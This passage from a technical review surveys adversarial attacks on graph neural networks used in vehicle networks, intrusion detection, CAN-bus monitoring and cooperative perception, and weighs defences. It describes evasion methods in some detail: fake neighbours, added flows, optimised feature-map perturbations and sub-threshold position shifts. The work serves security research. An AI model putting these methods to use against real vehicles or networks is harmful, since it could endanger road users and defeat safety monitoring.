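Some vehicular designs published since 2024 give an attacker different openings because they do not rely on a central processor. In the system of Ji and colleagues, each vehicle-to-vehicle link chooses its own subchannel and power level. The vehicles share these subchannels with the links that connect other users to the base station, so the ratio for vehicle link j is

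SINR_j = P_j g_j / ( σ² + I_base + I_vehicles )

P_j is the transmit power, g_j the channel's power gain and σ² the noise power. I_base and I_vehicles are the interference from base-station links and from other vehicle links, counting only transmitters on the same subchannel. The aim is to deliver safety messages between vehicles reliably and on time while disturbing the base-station links as little as possible.

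A vehicle might exploit this by overstating the interference on one subchannel so that its neighbours leave that subchannel free. The design limits the effect of false reports, because each layer of the model uses only a sample of a node's neighbours, and a given neighbour's report does not enter every update directly. The model also chooses its output from a short list, and many false reports would not change that choice. A report that did change it could put two safety messages on the same subchannel. Ji and colleagues expect aggregation over neighbours to suppress measurement noise, but they did not test deliberately misleading reports.

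*Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers vehicles that use the same radio power to communicate and to sense nearby objects. Its graph has one type of link for interference between these vehicles and another for tasks that share one vehicle's power budget. Through the second type, a false report about one task could affect another even if the two do not interfere with each other. For example, if a receiver reports a false channel value that leads a vehicle to spend more power transmitting to that receiver, less power remains for sensing.

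### Recent attacks on learned schedulers

A limited search found no attacks from 2025 or 2026 on these vehicular graph designs. The 2025 survey *Agentic Graph Neural Networks for Wireless Communications and Networking* still uses the attack of Ghasemi and colleagues as its example of adversarial manipulation. However, recent experiments on related systems address some weaknesses of the Ghasemi study.

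Zafari, Mohammadi and Swindlehurst (2026), in *Feasible but Not Safe*, measure the harm using the true channels. Their graph neural network assigns 10 users and 4 sensing targets to 8 access points, which are cooperating fixed radio stations. One malicious access point may alter only the statistics it reports about itself and its own measurements. An assignment counts as broken if it violates a physical rule, for example by giving an access point more tasks than it has radio circuits or by serving two mutually interfering users together.

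Without any attack, the network broke at least one rule in 73.5% of its plans, because training penalises violations but nothing enforces the rules afterwards. Liao and colleagues also include their sensing requirement as a training penalty, so it may need the same check.

Attempts to attract more users largely failed. Even when the malicious access point inflated its signal reports by a factor of 32, it gained at most 0.2 users on average. Sabotage was easier, as understating the interference between users raised the share of broken plans from 73% to 84%, and falsifying sensing strength raised it to 96%. These attacks only scale the reported values, so an attacker who used the model's gradients might do more damage.

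Zafari and colleagues then replaced each plan with the closest one that satisfies the rules. Without an attack, this repair worsened the scheduling objective by less than 0.1%. It removed every violation caused by the false sensing reports, since none of the rules depends on sensing strength. It worked less well against false interference reports, because it uses them to decide which users may share a slot. About 12% of the repaired plans still broke a rule when checked against the true channels.

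The server can detect these false reports by comparing the access points, since they all report interference for the same pairs of users. Zafari and colleagues flag an access point whose reports are unusually far below the group's median and raise its values towards those of the group. This caught the attacker about 99.5% of the time, with about 1% false alarms, and reduced the broken share from 12% to 4%. The interference graph of Ghasemi and colleagues lacks this redundancy because each interference channel ends at one receiver. A processor there would need another source for comparison, such as vehicle positions.

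*FGGM* (2025) attacks a learned scheduler that decides which users a base station serves together and does not use a graph. A group of dishonest users shares one set of false reports about their own channels. The group's leader computes these reports from the scheduler's model, so the attackers need access to it. The calculation covers the whole normal range of the victims' channels, so according to the paper the reports remain effective when the victims move. The attackers do not have to recalculate them during the attack.

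Of these experiments, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is the most directly related to vehicles. It tests attacks on a reinforcement-learning agent that divides a cellular network's radio resources among vehicles. The agent does not use a graph neural network, and the attacker has full access to the agent. False signal measurements reduced users' data rates by up to 40% and increased delay by up to 150%.

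The packet figures are harder to interpret. The abstract reports a 77.74% reduction in packet delivery and a 20% increase in packet losses, while the introduction describes the 77.74% as packet loss in the service reserved for urgent, low-delay messages. That service carries traffic such as remote driving commands, and the average data rate over the whole network would be a poor measure of harm to such traffic.

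## Evading detectors of misbehaving vehicles and network intrusions

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true, because the vehicle signs whatever position and speed its software supplies. Misbehaviour detectors therefore check the content. *VEHIGAN*, by Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues, describes a system in which detectors in vehicles or roadside units report suspicious messages to a central authority, which can revoke the sender's credentials. An attacker who evades detection can keep a dishonest vehicle in the network, and one who triggers false alarms could get an honest vehicle excluded.

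### Comparing a vehicle with its neighbours

A detector that examines one sender at a time can check whether the sender's positions, speeds and accelerations agree with each other. Vehicle m in the earlier example passes this check because it adds the same offset to every position. Its neighbours have better evidence because each one measures the strength of m's signal, and m cannot falsify that measurement simply by writing a false value into its message.

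Suppose that all five neighbours receive the message and that signal power falls by 37.6 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, as in the radio example.

| Receiver | True distance | Claimed distance | Signal compared with what the claim implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 200 m | 474 m | 14 dB too strong |
| v2 | 100 m | 381 m | 22 dB too strong |
| v3 | 150 m | 180 m | 3 dB too strong |
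| v4 | 400 m | 212 m | 10 dB too weak |
| v5 | 500 m | 292 m | 9 dB too weak |

Vehicle m could deceive v2 by transmitting with 22 dB less power, but v4 would then receive a signal 32 dB too weak. With an ordinary antenna, changing the power shifts all five values equally, so m can deceive any one receiver but not both v2 and v4 at once. A graph neural network can learn to combine such measurements through message passing.

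Greco and colleagues simulated a detector that pairs a graph neural network with a separate module that looks for changes in position. They report high accuracy for the spoofing scenarios they modelled, but this doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Real signals are also noisier than the table suggests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sybil-TraceGuard* that signal strength is sensitive to interference from the surroundings. Such interference could easily hide the 3 dB discrepancy at v3.

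Comparison with neighbours also gives an attacker a reason to invent neighbours. In the toy graph, vehicle c has a one-layer score of −0.929, and the detector flags it. Suppose c creates two fake vehicles with the normal-looking feature value 1, close to itself and within range of the roadside unit. The two fakes and c then have links to each other and to R, and c's score becomes

−2/4 + 0.2/√(4·6) + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.041

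The detector now classifies c as normal, although c's own feature has not changed. Both fakes get the same score of 0.041.

Xu and colleagues designed their detector to find fake identities by classifying each identity as a normal vehicle, a physical attacker or a fake. One of their four test attacks arranges fake vehicles in a fixed formation to simulate congestion, and another copies neighbours' messages under false identities so that the motion looks normal. Blocking a single identity achieves little when the attacker can switch to another, so the detector tries to trace the fakes back to the vehicle that sends their messages.

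During training, Xu and colleagues shuffle features and links and penalise the model if its outputs change. This encourages stability under random changes, but not necessarily under changes an attacker chooses.

### The data behind the detectors

Researchers need labelled examples of misbehaviour, and real ones are scarce. VeReMi, the dataset of van der Heijden and colleagues, contains 225 simulations of 100 seconds each. They cover five attacks, three traffic densities and three probabilities that a vehicle becomes an attacker (10%, 20% and 30%), with five repetitions of each combination. The sparsest traffic has 35 to 39 vehicles and the densest 491 to 519.

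In all five attacks, the attacker reports a false position. In four of them, this is a fixed point, a fixed offset from its true position, a random point on the map, or a random point near its true position. In the fifth, the attacker behaves normally for a while, then repeatedly reports the same position as if it had stopped. The dataset logs the messages each vehicle received, including the claimed position and speed and the measured signal strength. A separate file records the true values.

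VeReMi has two limits for adversarial tests. Every attacker in a simulation uses the same attack, so testers cannot use the data to study how different attacks interact. The logs are also fixed, so neither the vehicles nor the attackers can react to a detector's decisions. A tester could still change an attacker's claimed positions and rebuild the graph, because a false position does not affect which vehicles receive the radio signal. But the test would not capture how honest drivers react to the false position, such as by braking.

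Received messages must be converted into a graph before a graph neural network can use them. Yuce and colleagues consider existing misbehaviour datasets unsuitable for graph neural networks and provide an algorithm to convert them. Their own graphs come from another dataset, BurST-ADMA, according to the data repository *BurST-ADMA Dataset For Spatio-Temporal GNNs* (Yüce, 2026). The conversion adds clustering information at each time step before generating the graphs. If the clusters depend on reported positions, a false position could move a vehicle into a different cluster.

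The model is a modified EvolveGCN-O, a graph convolutional network whose weights change at each time step. Yuce and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.92% and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 97.35%, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than guessing. For a detector with two classes, these figures imply that about 1.5% of the samples were misbehaving, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 98.5% accurate.

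The reported recall, 99.9196%, equals the accuracy after rounding. Recall averaged over the classes in proportion to their size always equals accuracy, so the figure is probably this average rather than the share of misbehaviour that the detector caught. Based on the correlation coefficient, the detector caught between about 95% and 100% of misbehaviour. This is still a strong result, but nobody had optimised the misbehaviour against the detector.

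### Perturbed vehicle messages

A limited search found no published attack computed against a graph-based detector of false vehicle messages. The closest vehicular experiment, by Shahriar and colleagues, used VehiGAN, a detector that is not a graph neural network. VehiGAN assigns an anomaly score to ten consecutive messages from one vehicle, using 12 features such as velocity components and changes in position.

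Shahriar and colleagues train a generative adversarial network on simulated honest traffic. One of its neural networks produces imitation traffic, and the other learns to distinguish the imitation from the training data. They keep the second network as the detector and set its threshold so that it flags fewer than 1% of honest samples.

Two attacks use the fast gradient sign method. One raises the score of an honest vehicle to cause a false alarm, and the other lowers the score of a misbehaving vehicle to hide it. An attacker with full access to the detector who changed the input values by 1% raised the false-alarm rate to about 50%, averaged over the ten best models, while random noise of the same size did not raise it at all. A 2% change raised the rate to nearly 100%, compared with less than 40% for noise.

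Attempts to hide misbehaviour failed against all ten models. Shahriar and colleagues explain that the perturbed samples moved away from the range of honest traffic, so they still looked anomalous. They describe the models as inherently robust to this attack, but tried only a single gradient step, not a stronger method such as PGD.

Perturbations computed to cause false alarms in one model affected the others about as much as random noise. VehiGAN therefore keeps several good models and averages a random selection of them for each decision. Against an attacker with access to all the models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for most configurations with at least six candidate models and at least five in use. That test also used a single gradient step.

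Some of the perturbed inputs may also be impossible to produce with any sequence of messages a vehicle could send. The attack changes each of the 12 features separately, but a vehicle broadcasts only the raw values from which the detector calculates them. Changing the reported heading, for example, alters ten of the 12 features together.

The false-alarm attack also requires changes to the honest vehicle's own data. An attacker in another vehicle cannot alter a signed message without invalidating the signature, so it would have to deceive the victim's sensors. With a graph detector, the attacker might not have to change the victim's data at all. In the toy graph, a new link to c was enough to get vehicle a flagged.

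An attacker may not need gradients to avoid VehiGAN. When a vehicle adds a constant offset to its reported position, as vehicle m does, VehiGAN and every other detector in the comparison separated false messages from genuine ones no better than chance. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding a map check for this case. Averaged over all 35 types of misbehaviour, VehiGAN was also slightly less accurate than an autoencoder (a simpler neural network) that used the same features.

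The journal version, *VehiGAN* (2025), considers an attacker who sends false data and adds a perturbation to mask it, which is closer to what a dishonest vehicle would want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) describes another way to evade a detector that does not use a graph. Its attacker knows only summary statistics of normal traffic, such as means and standard deviations, and either fills gaps in the data with crafted values or suppresses some of the features. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes attackers who corrupt the training data by reversing the labels of selected samples.

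### Hiding among ordinary connections

The best evidence about attacks on the graph itself comes from computer networks. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) tests detectors of malicious traffic between computers. Each node in the graph combines an internet address and a port number, and each link is a flow, which summarises one communication's duration, number of bytes and similar features.

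They used two graph neural networks. E-GraphSAGE classifies the links of this graph directly. LineGraphSAGE first turns every flow into a node and joins two nodes if their flows share an endpoint, then classifies the nodes.

The attacker has already taken over at least one machine and wants to hide its malicious traffic. It knows some of the other machines but not the model's parameters or its full set of features, and it has no access to the software that builds the graph. Venturi and colleagues allow it only to add links and nodes, since deleting a recorded flow would require access to protected equipment. The added traffic must look plausible, and the original malicious traffic stays unchanged. These rules give four variants:

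| What the attacker adds | Effect on detection by E-GraphSAGE |
|---|---|
| Harmless flows from compromised nodes to random destinations | Large losses for most botnets with one flow per compromised node |
| Malicious flows from compromised nodes to random destinations | Smaller losses at first; detection sometimes recovered as more flows were added |
| Flows that appear to come from uncompromised machines | Not tested, because common network protections block them |
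| Harmless flows to new nodes | No visible effect with one new node; close to zero detection for almost all threats with 1,000 nodes and 20 flows to each |

The tests covered five botnets in the CTU-13 dataset and eight kinds of attack in ToN-IoT, with a separate detector for each. Before the adversarial attacks, E-GraphSAGE detected an average of 93% of malicious flows in CTU-13 and 97% in ToN-IoT. LineGraphSAGE was more resistant, but in most CTU-13 cases it detected less than half of the malicious flows once the attacker had added more than five harmless flows per compromised node.

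Venturi and colleagues describe the number of new communications as negligible, but "one flow" means one for every compromised node, and a single machine can account for many nodes because each port counts separately. In the test graph for the Neris botnet, the attack adds 13,755 flows, or 2.9% of the original number. For the Menti botnet it adds 201, almost one for each of the 204 malicious flows the attacker wants to hide.

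The results may also understate how effective new nodes are. One harmless flow per compromised node adds 13,755 links to the Neris graph, while one new node with one flow adds a single link. Even the largest attack with new nodes adds only 20,000 links. A fair comparison would give both variants the same number of flows.

Detection of denial-of-service traffic hardly changed when the attacker added harmless flows. Venturi and colleagues suggest that the attacker had too little influence because that test set had only 202 compromised nodes, but the Menti graph had 201 and its detector was among the most vulnerable. A more likely explanation is that the malicious flows diluted the effect of the harmless ones. Each compromised node in the denial-of-service data had about 23 malicious flows on average, compared with one in the Menti data. If a model averages over a node's flows, one added harmless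 flow makes up half of the average for a typical Menti node but only about 4% for a denial-of-service node.

The detectors resisted changes to features much better. Venturi and colleagues increased the duration, byte counts and packet counts of malicious flows by fixed amounts. On CTU-13, this reduced the detection rate of a random forest, a conventional classifier without a graph, to about 10%, but barely lowered the rates of both graph neural networks. The attacker did not use gradients to choose these changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle an optimised feature attack.

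Adding harmless flows to a compromised machine resembles surrounding a dishonest vehicle with normal-looking fakes. However, a computer can contact almost any other machine on its network and choose each link separately, whereas a vehicle's links follow from its claimed position. A false position can also remove links, which Venturi and colleagues do not allow the attacker to do. The false data a vehicle reports is a node feature, but the network attacker leaves the malicious flows unchanged.

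### Training on added links

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to make E-GraphSAGE resistant to these attacks through adversarial training. The paper, which they released publicly in August 2026, first appeared at a 2025 conference. The training has two stages:

1. Train the detector on the original graph for 100 rounds.
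2. Continue for another 100 rounds while adding a growing number of altered copies of harmless flows. Each copy keeps its features, but both of its endpoints become nodes with very few links.

They chose such nodes because a few new links can change their surroundings most. The original flows remain in the graph, so the procedure only adds links.

The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On clean data, the average F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. The attacks added as many as 20 harmless or malicious flows per compromised node, or as many as 1,000 new nodes. New nodes reduced the ordinary detector's performance only when there were more than 100.

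The largest improvement was for Menti under attacks with harmless flows, where hardening raised the average detection rate from 2.7% to 92.6%. The ordinary detector had caught every malicious Menti flow on clean data. Galli and colleagues report particularly clear gains for four other threats, but no hardened detector caught everything.

Menti is the best of 13 cases. The test also favoured the defence, because both the adversarial training and the most damaging attack add harmless flows with realistic features, and differ mainly in which nodes the flows connect. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and looks for links that it handles badly.

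They also left out LineGraphSAGE, which had resisted the original attacks better. They compared the hardened detector only with an undefended one, so it is unclear whether random endpoints would have worked as well as nodes with few links. During attacks, they measured the detection rate but not false alarms. None of the data came from vehicles, but this omission would matter on a road, where a detector could catch more dishonest vehicles simply by flagging more vehicles of every kind.

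### Inside the vehicle

Graph detectors also monitor the controller area network, or CAN bus, which carries messages between a vehicle's engine, brakes and other systems. CAN has no built-in authentication. In a masquerade attack, an attacker silences one control unit and sends false values under its identifier at the usual rate.

The same limited search found no studies that compute adversarial perturbations against a graph-based CAN detector. Broader research on automotive intrusion detectors does cover adversarial manipulation, as in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025).

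*Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026) reviews nine earlier graph neural networks for CAN and presents a new one, PhantoMasq. PhantoMasq divides the traffic into short windows and turns each into a graph of the order in which message identifiers follow one another. The node features are simple statistics of the transmitted values. The model then classifies the whole graph as normal or under attack.

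They measure how often the model gives a randomly chosen attacked window a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Average result |
|---|---|
| False values for four wheel speeds | 99.9% |
| Speedometer at its maximum value | 98.8% |
| Reversing lights off or on (a single bit) | 91.3% or 88.8% |
| Engine coolant temperature at its maximum value | 83.1% |

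The coolant attack changes a value drastically, but it affects a message that the vehicle sends only ten times a second. At the shortest window length, 78% of the windows recorded during the attack contained no message with that identifier, so they held no trace of the attack for the detector to find. Only about 5% of all windows were malicious, and many alarms would have been false. The average precision was 0.218, compared with 0.054 for guessing.

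Ameen and colleagues warn that tests with extreme values may overstate how well a detector performs against attackers who send plausible ones. They also assume that an attacker cannot perfectly reproduce the statistical patterns and message order of normal traffic. An attacker with access to the model would not need to, because an optimised attack only has to find a false value that keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold.

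## Attacks on perception shared between vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. The vehicles can share raw measurements, which need a lot of bandwidth, or finished lists of detected objects, which leave out much of the context. Most research systems share an intermediate form, the features that a neural network computes partway through detection. A false message can make the receiving vehicle miss real objects or detect ones that don't exist.

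### Feature maps as node features

An early system that fuses these features with a graph neural network is V2VNet, which Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2020), in *V2VNet*, designed for self-driving cars. It works as follows:

1. Each car's network turns its LiDAR scans (laser distance measurements) into a feature map, a grid seen from above with a list of numbers in every cell.
2. The car compresses the map and broadcasts it to cars within 70 metres.
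3. The receiver builds a graph whose nodes are itself and the senders. Each car's map is its node's feature.
4. The receiver corrects for delay, aligns the maps with its own position and runs several rounds of message passing, averaging the maps where they overlap.
5. Further layers turn the result into boxes around the detected objects and forecasts of their movement.

The radio links determine which nodes are in the graph, but all message passing happens inside the receiver's computer. A false feature map changes one row of the feature matrix X but not the adjacency matrix A. It affects the receiver's node both directly and through the nodes that represent honest cars. Unlike a reported speed, the numbers in a feature map have no plain meaning that a plausibility check could test.

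Detectors are usually judged by average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, with overlap measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On simulated traffic, with a required overlap of 0.7, V2VNet raised average precision from 68.5 out of 100 for a single car to 89.9.

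Other systems fuse the maps differently. AttFusion uses learned attention weights, CoBEVT uses a transformer, and the simplest systems average the maps. All of them combine a node's features with those of its neighbours, so the same kind of attack applies whether or not their designers describe them as graph networks.

### One malicious sender

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks V2VNet through a single sender. The attacker replaces its map m with m + δ, where no entry of δ is larger than 0.1. It uses PGD to find a δ that lowers the scores of objects the receiver would have detected and raises the scores of objects in empty places. The attacker has full access to the model, a natural assumption if all the cars run the same one.

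The table shows average precision before and after the attack, at a required overlap of 0.7. The number of cars includes the attacker and the victim.

| Fusion | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, mean | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
| Graph network, median | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |
| Plain average | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |

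Random noise of the same size had no effect. Honest senders dilute the attack. In a plain average, the attacker's share falls from a half with two cars to a sixth with six. The median is more robust because one extreme value barely moves it, but it also discards useful information, which lowers performance on clean data by about two points with six cars.

With four cars, the attacked receiver's average precision was 52.3, compared with 68.5 for a single car in the V2VNet experiments. The comparison is rough because these were separate tests on the same dataset, but it suggests that a car in a small group would do better to ignore its neighbours than to trust a malicious one. More attackers do more damage. With three attackers among six cars, average precision fell to 51.6 when they worked independently and 35.1 when they optimised their messages together.

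Tu and colleagues took only one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation. This works because the scene changes little in a tenth of a second. When they started from scratch on each frame, average precision with two cars fell only to 57.0.

The attack depended heavily on access to the model. A perturbation computed on a separately trained surrogate of the same design lowered average precision only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks can do the same job with different internal features, and even the same features in a different order would defeat the attack. When the attacker intercepted real messages and trained the surrogate to imitate their features, average precision fell to 72.5.

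### A generator instead of a search

Cars from different manufacturers will probably not share one model. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study systems in which vehicles have different sensors and networks, and a translation module converts incoming features into a form the receiver can use. They argue that optimising a new perturbation for every frame is impractical in such systems.

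Time is one obstacle for the attacker, because the receiver has to finish each frame within 100 milliseconds and 500 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds on an embedded automotive computer. The search also requires the true positions of the objects and repeated gradient calculations through the victim's detector.

Even with unlimited time, an attacker can get little useful information from the gradient. In three of the five systems tested, the gradient was zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the attacker's message. The attack's loss counts only the detector cells that should respond to a real object, and in these systems each cell depends only on the features at its own location. PGD suppresses those cells, but neighbouring cells still produce a box around the object.

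The alternative, HetPoison, moves the optimisation to a training phase before the attack. A convolutional network G learns from recorded drives, using a copy of a perception model and the true object positions. During the attack, it computes the perturbation in one pass:

δ = ε(x) ⊙ tanh( G(c) )

Here c contains the attacker's own features, the receiver's broadcast and a summary of the other senders' broadcasts. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so δ cannot exceed the budget ε(x). Because G is convolutional, it changes neighbouring cells together. Each pass takes about 2 milliseconds and needs no labels, queries or gradients.

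Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the attack on OPV2V-H, a simulated dataset, and V2X-Real, which contains recordings from two cars and two roadside units. The V2X-Real columns give results for a car and a roadside unit with different types of LiDAR. All figures are average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| System | OPV2V-H: clean | PGD | HetPoison | V2X-Real: clean | PGD | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
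| HEAL | 86.6 | 27.7 | 20.0 | 74.4 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| STAMP | 89.9 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 72.0 | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| CodeFilling | 87.6 | 80.0 | 70.9 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | 88.0 | 36.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| UniTrans | 88.2 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 74.6 | 7.0 | 8.9 |

CodeFilling was the most resistant to attack. Its vehicles send entries from a fixed codebook, so a perturbation matters only if it changes which entry the system selects. In simulation, even an attacker who could send any entries lowered the score only to 68.6. GenComm rebuilds the features through a random process, and the paper attributes HetPoison's weak result in simulation to the attack being unable to adapt to that randomness. This can't be the whole explanation, because GenComm's performance collapsed on the real recordings.

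In simulation, HetPoison also removed detected objects that only the receiver's own LiDAR could see, 39% of them on HEAL and 51% on STAMP, so the receiver lost some of its own detections as well as its neighbours' help. On V2X-Real, replacing the attacker's message with zeros changed average precision by at most 1.1 points, so nearly all the damage came from the false data.

These perturbations are large. At the budget in the table, each number can change by up to the receiver's own value at that position, or by the average value if that is larger. HetPoison's perturbation was 56% of the size of the attacker's clean message for HEAL, 98% for STAMP and 152% for CodeFilling. Random noise alone, within the same budget, lowered HEAL to 74.4 and STAMP to 71.6. HetPoison can also be conspicuous. On UniTrans, it increased the number of false boxes per frame from 5.3 to 55.1, although it reduced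 the number on HEAL and STAMP.

### Transfer between systems and datasets

The results in the table come from generators trained against the victim's own model. The attacker needs no access to that model while driving, but had full access to it beforehand. Results varied widely when the victim used a different system from the one the generator was trained on. A generator trained on STAMP lowered HEAL to 20.4, almost as far as the generator trained on HEAL itself. No generator trained on another system lowered CodeFilling below 84.7.

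The attack transferred poorly from simulated to real data. A generator trained on simulated GenComm data lowered the score on V2X-Real from 77.1 to 74.4, while one trained on V2X-Real lowered it to 15.3. The largest drop in any simulated-to-real test was about 8.5 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues could run this test only on GenComm, because the other systems' messages have different dimensions in the two datasets. GenComm's generator was already weak in simulation, so the test provides little evidence about how HEAL or STAMP would fare.

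The attack therefore works well on real recordings after training on real recordings. The experiments altered features in software and did not involve transmissions between moving cars.

### Checking for consensus

Adversarial training is one possible defence. Tu and colleagues used it to raise V2VNet's score under attack from 52.3 to 90.0 with four cars, but they trained and tested on the same kind of attack. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Among Us* that a different detector, trained against PGD, scored 75.6 under PGD but only 43.2 under another standard attack.

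Their own defence, ROBOSAC, does not need to know the attack. It assumes that honest messages should add to what a car sees without contradicting it:

1. The receiver detects objects using only its own sensors.
2. It selects s senders at random and detects objects again using their messages.
3. If the two sets of boxes overlap enough, it accepts the shared result.
4. Otherwise it tries another random group. After N failures, it falls back on its own sensors.

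If a share η of the senders are attackers, a group of s contains none with probability (1 − η)^s. To find at least one clean group with probability p, the receiver needs

N = ln(1 − p) / ln( 1 − (1 − η)^s )

attempts, rounded up. For groups of three with 20% attackers and p = 0.99, this gives seven.

The formula slightly overestimates the chance of success for small groups because it treats the senders as independent draws. With one attacker among five senders, a group of four is free of attackers 20% of the time, but the formula gives 41%. The nine attempts calculated from the formula would therefore succeed 87% of the time instead of 99%, which is consistent with the 89% measured in the experiment.

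In a simulated scene with six vehicles, one of them malicious, an undefended detector had an average precision of 39.7 at a required overlap of 0.5. Average precision was 63.5 with the receiver's own sensors alone and 77.3 with ROBOSAC using up to seven attempts, close to the 78.0 for three senders known to be honest. The detector used plain averaging, and the test covered only 100 frames.

Time limits the number of attempts. Detection took 17 milliseconds with the receiver's own sensors and 27 milliseconds for each group on a desktop graphics card, so only three attempts would fit into 100 milliseconds. ROBOSAC found a clean group within three attempts in 77% of frames, and average precision was 74.8.

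The receiver also has to know roughly what share of senders is malicious. Li, Fang and colleagues estimate this by trusting everyone at first and then trying smaller groups, but they assume that the share stays fixed. An attacker with several fake identities could suddenly raise that share. When 80% of senders are attackers, finding even one honest sender can take 21 attempts. The later *CP-uniGuard* (2025) presents a consensus check that needs no prior estimate.

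### When consensus fails

A comparison with the receiver's own view cannot confirm an object the receiver does not see. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two defenses, ROBOSAC and LUCIA, against the HetPoison attack on OPV2V-H. LUCIA gives less weight to senders whose features look unusual. The table shows the share of previously detected objects that the receiver missed under attack.

| System and objects | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA |
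|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL, all | 75.6% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| HEAL, seen only by senders | 89.1% | 85.5% | 69.1% |
| STAMP, all | 91.2% | 15.4% | 32.5% |
| STAMP, seen only by senders | 88.0% | 97.8% | 66.3% |
| CodeFilling, all | 18.6% | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| CodeFilling, seen only by senders | 96.5% | 97.4% | 74.8% |

Objects seen only by the senders made up about 5% of the total, so they hardly affect the overall figures, but they are the main reason to share perception. The defence probably causes some of the misses, because if ROBOSAC rejects a message, the receiver also loses any true objects that only that sender saw. This may explain why the receiver missed more of these objects on STAMP with ROBOSAC than without it. LUCIA recovered more of them, but raised false boxes per frame on HEAL and STAMP from 4.2 to about 5.5.

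Other honest vehicles can cover some of the receiver's blind spots. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) had these vehicles jointly check for fabricated data by comparing which areas each found free or occupied. This method detected 91.5% of simulated attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes a newer defence that learns how consistent the observations of each pair of vehicles are and gives suspicious senders less weight.

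Small changes can get past all these comparisons. Li, Fang and colleagues warned that an attack with subtle effects on the output might evade ROBOSAC, though they knew of none. Zhang, Zhang and Mao have since built one in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026). It shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame, rather than inventing or deleting one. The occupancy check raises an alarm when the views disagree over about 2.7 square metres. An invented car four metres long and two wide covers eight square metres, but moving a real car of that size half a metre sideways adds only two. Feature comparisons also miss the shift, because it alters fewer than 0.04% of the locations on the map.

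The attack worked against both types of fusion. In single-frame tests, it moved the detected box close to the intended position in 94.0% of cases for V2VNet and 93.3% for CoBEVT. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. When repeated over several frames, the small shifts can make a car in the next lane appear to be changing lanes, and they caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 driving simulations.

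Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose comparing features only around objects that could affect the car's next move, so that the rest of the map does not dilute the signal. The method detected 58% to 84% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect, but they also moved the box less reliably.

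## Defences and how to test them

Several defences in the earlier sections, such as RDAT for traffic forecasters, did well against one attack and badly against another. General defences for graph neural networks have a similar record. Researchers learned how weak many of them were only when they designed attacks tailored to each defence.

Most defences cut or weaken suspicious links, train the model on attacked graphs, compute a guaranteed limit on the damage an attack can do, or reject physically implausible inputs.

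### Cutting suspicious links

Attacks on citation networks mostly add links between dissimilar nodes, so an obvious remedy is to find such links and give them less weight. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, do this at every layer of an existing model. They measure the similarity of two linked nodes by the cosine of their current representations,

s_uv = ( h_u · h_v ) / ( ‖h_u‖ · ‖h_v‖ )

and turn the similarities into weights for message passing:

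w_uv = ( s_uv / Σ_k s_uk ) · n_u / (n_u + 1) for each neighbour v

w_uu = 1 / (n_u + 1) for the node itself

Here the sum runs over the neighbours that still count, and n_u is their number. In the paper, the model learns which links to drop altogether. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the released code instead drops every link with a cosine below 0.1. After the first layer, the method blends each weight with the previous layer's weight, so that links do not vanish abruptly.

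In the toy graph, a false link from c to a lowered a's one-layer score from 0.571 to −0.276. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. Vehicle a (feature 1) therefore has a similarity of 1 with the roadside unit R (0.2) and −1 with c (−2), so the code's rule cuts the false link. That leaves a with one neighbour, so a and R each get a weight of 1/2, and a's score is 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.6. Under this rule, the score would also be 0.6 if c had never added the link.

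GNNGuard's extra computation grows only linearly with the number of links. In Zhang and Zitnik's tests on Cora, it raised a graph convolutional network's accuracy under Nettack from 25% to 70.5%. They designed it for poisoned training graphs, but the same link weighting also applies when a trained model processes a new graph.

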